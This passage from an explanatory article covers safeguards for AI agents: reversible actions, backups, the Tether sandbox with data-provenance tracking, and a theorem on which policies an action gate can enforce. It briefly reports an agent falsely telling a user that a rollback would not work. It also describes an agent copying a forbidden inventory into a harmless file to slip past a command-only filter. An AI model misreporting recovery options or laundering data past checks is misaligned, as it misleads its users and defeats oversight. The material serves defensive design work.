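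Reversible operations limit the harm from permitted actions, as QO-Advisor's single rule changes do for query plans. Delaying deletions gives people time to notice a mistake. Backups help only if the agent can't delete them, so they need separate credentials and a separate location. Somebody also has to test them. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, and he didn't learn otherwise until he tried it during the emergency.

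### Rules outside the model

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), which comes mostly from Google DeepMind and Google, combines reversibility with rules that the model cannot change. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the real file system, records what the command does, and holds back outgoing network requests. It applies the changes only if the rules permit them, and otherwise discards the layer.

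Tether also tracks where data came from. Suppose a company forbids uploading its server inventory. The agent uploads a harmless report, copies the inventory into the report file, and then repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because it marked the report as sensitive when the agent copied the inventory into it. A filter that checked only the command would treat both uploads the same way.

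In controlled tests with coding agents, Tether blocked every attack that it could trace, but it also stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on another. The first result excludes attacks that act through a database or a background service, because Tether cannot follow what happens inside either one. It can only detect a request to them and block it altogether. An agent that runs a database could not do its job if every query were blocked, so the database's own permissions have to limit which queries it can run.

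### Which rules a check can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analyses what any check of this kind can achieve. A gate intercepts each proposed action before it takes effect, and allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. Ray requires that the gate never let a violation through and never interfere with a sequence of actions that obeys the policy.

Ray proves that a gate can do both only for safety policies, meaning those where every violation becomes certain after some finite sequence of actions. One example is a daily cap on payments to each recipient. If the cap is $1,000 and the agent has sent a recipient $800 today, the gate blocks a further payment of $300 but would allow one of $200. The gate must also have enough memory to recognise forbidden sequences. For this cap, it needs one running total per recipient per day.

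Some reasonable policies fall outside this class. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has no information about whether the confirmation will come. It cannot take the money back later if it allows the payment, but blocking the payment may stop an agent that was about to confirm. A company can often get what it wants by reversing the order. For example, instead of requiring that every deleted table eventually get a backup, which no gate can ensure, it can have the gate refuse any deletion unless a recent backup exists.

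The theorem assumes that the gate can correctly determine whether each condition in its rules holds. An accurate inventory can show whether a volume belongs to production, but not whether a command is consistent with what the user meant. A gate that uses a language model to judge the user's meaning will sometimes get it wrong. For such cases, Ray shows that each rate of missed violations has a minimum rate of needless blocks, which no combination of judges using the same information can reduce.

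When harmful commands are rare, even a good judge can block many more harmless commands than harmful ones. Suppose ten of 10,000 commands are harmful, and a judge misses 5% of those and blocks 2% of the rest. It will block nine or ten harmful commands and about 200 harmless ones. If a person has to review each block, about 95% of the reviews will be false alarms, and the reviewer may start approving commands by habit. Exact rules for the few most destructive commands avoid much of this work.

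Error rates measured on an agent without a gate may also be wrong for an agent with one. After the gate blocks a command, the agent proposes commands it would not otherwise have proposed, which changes the mix the gate has to check. Engineers therefore need to test the agent and the gate together on a copy of the system, including cases where the gate blocks a step the task seems to need.
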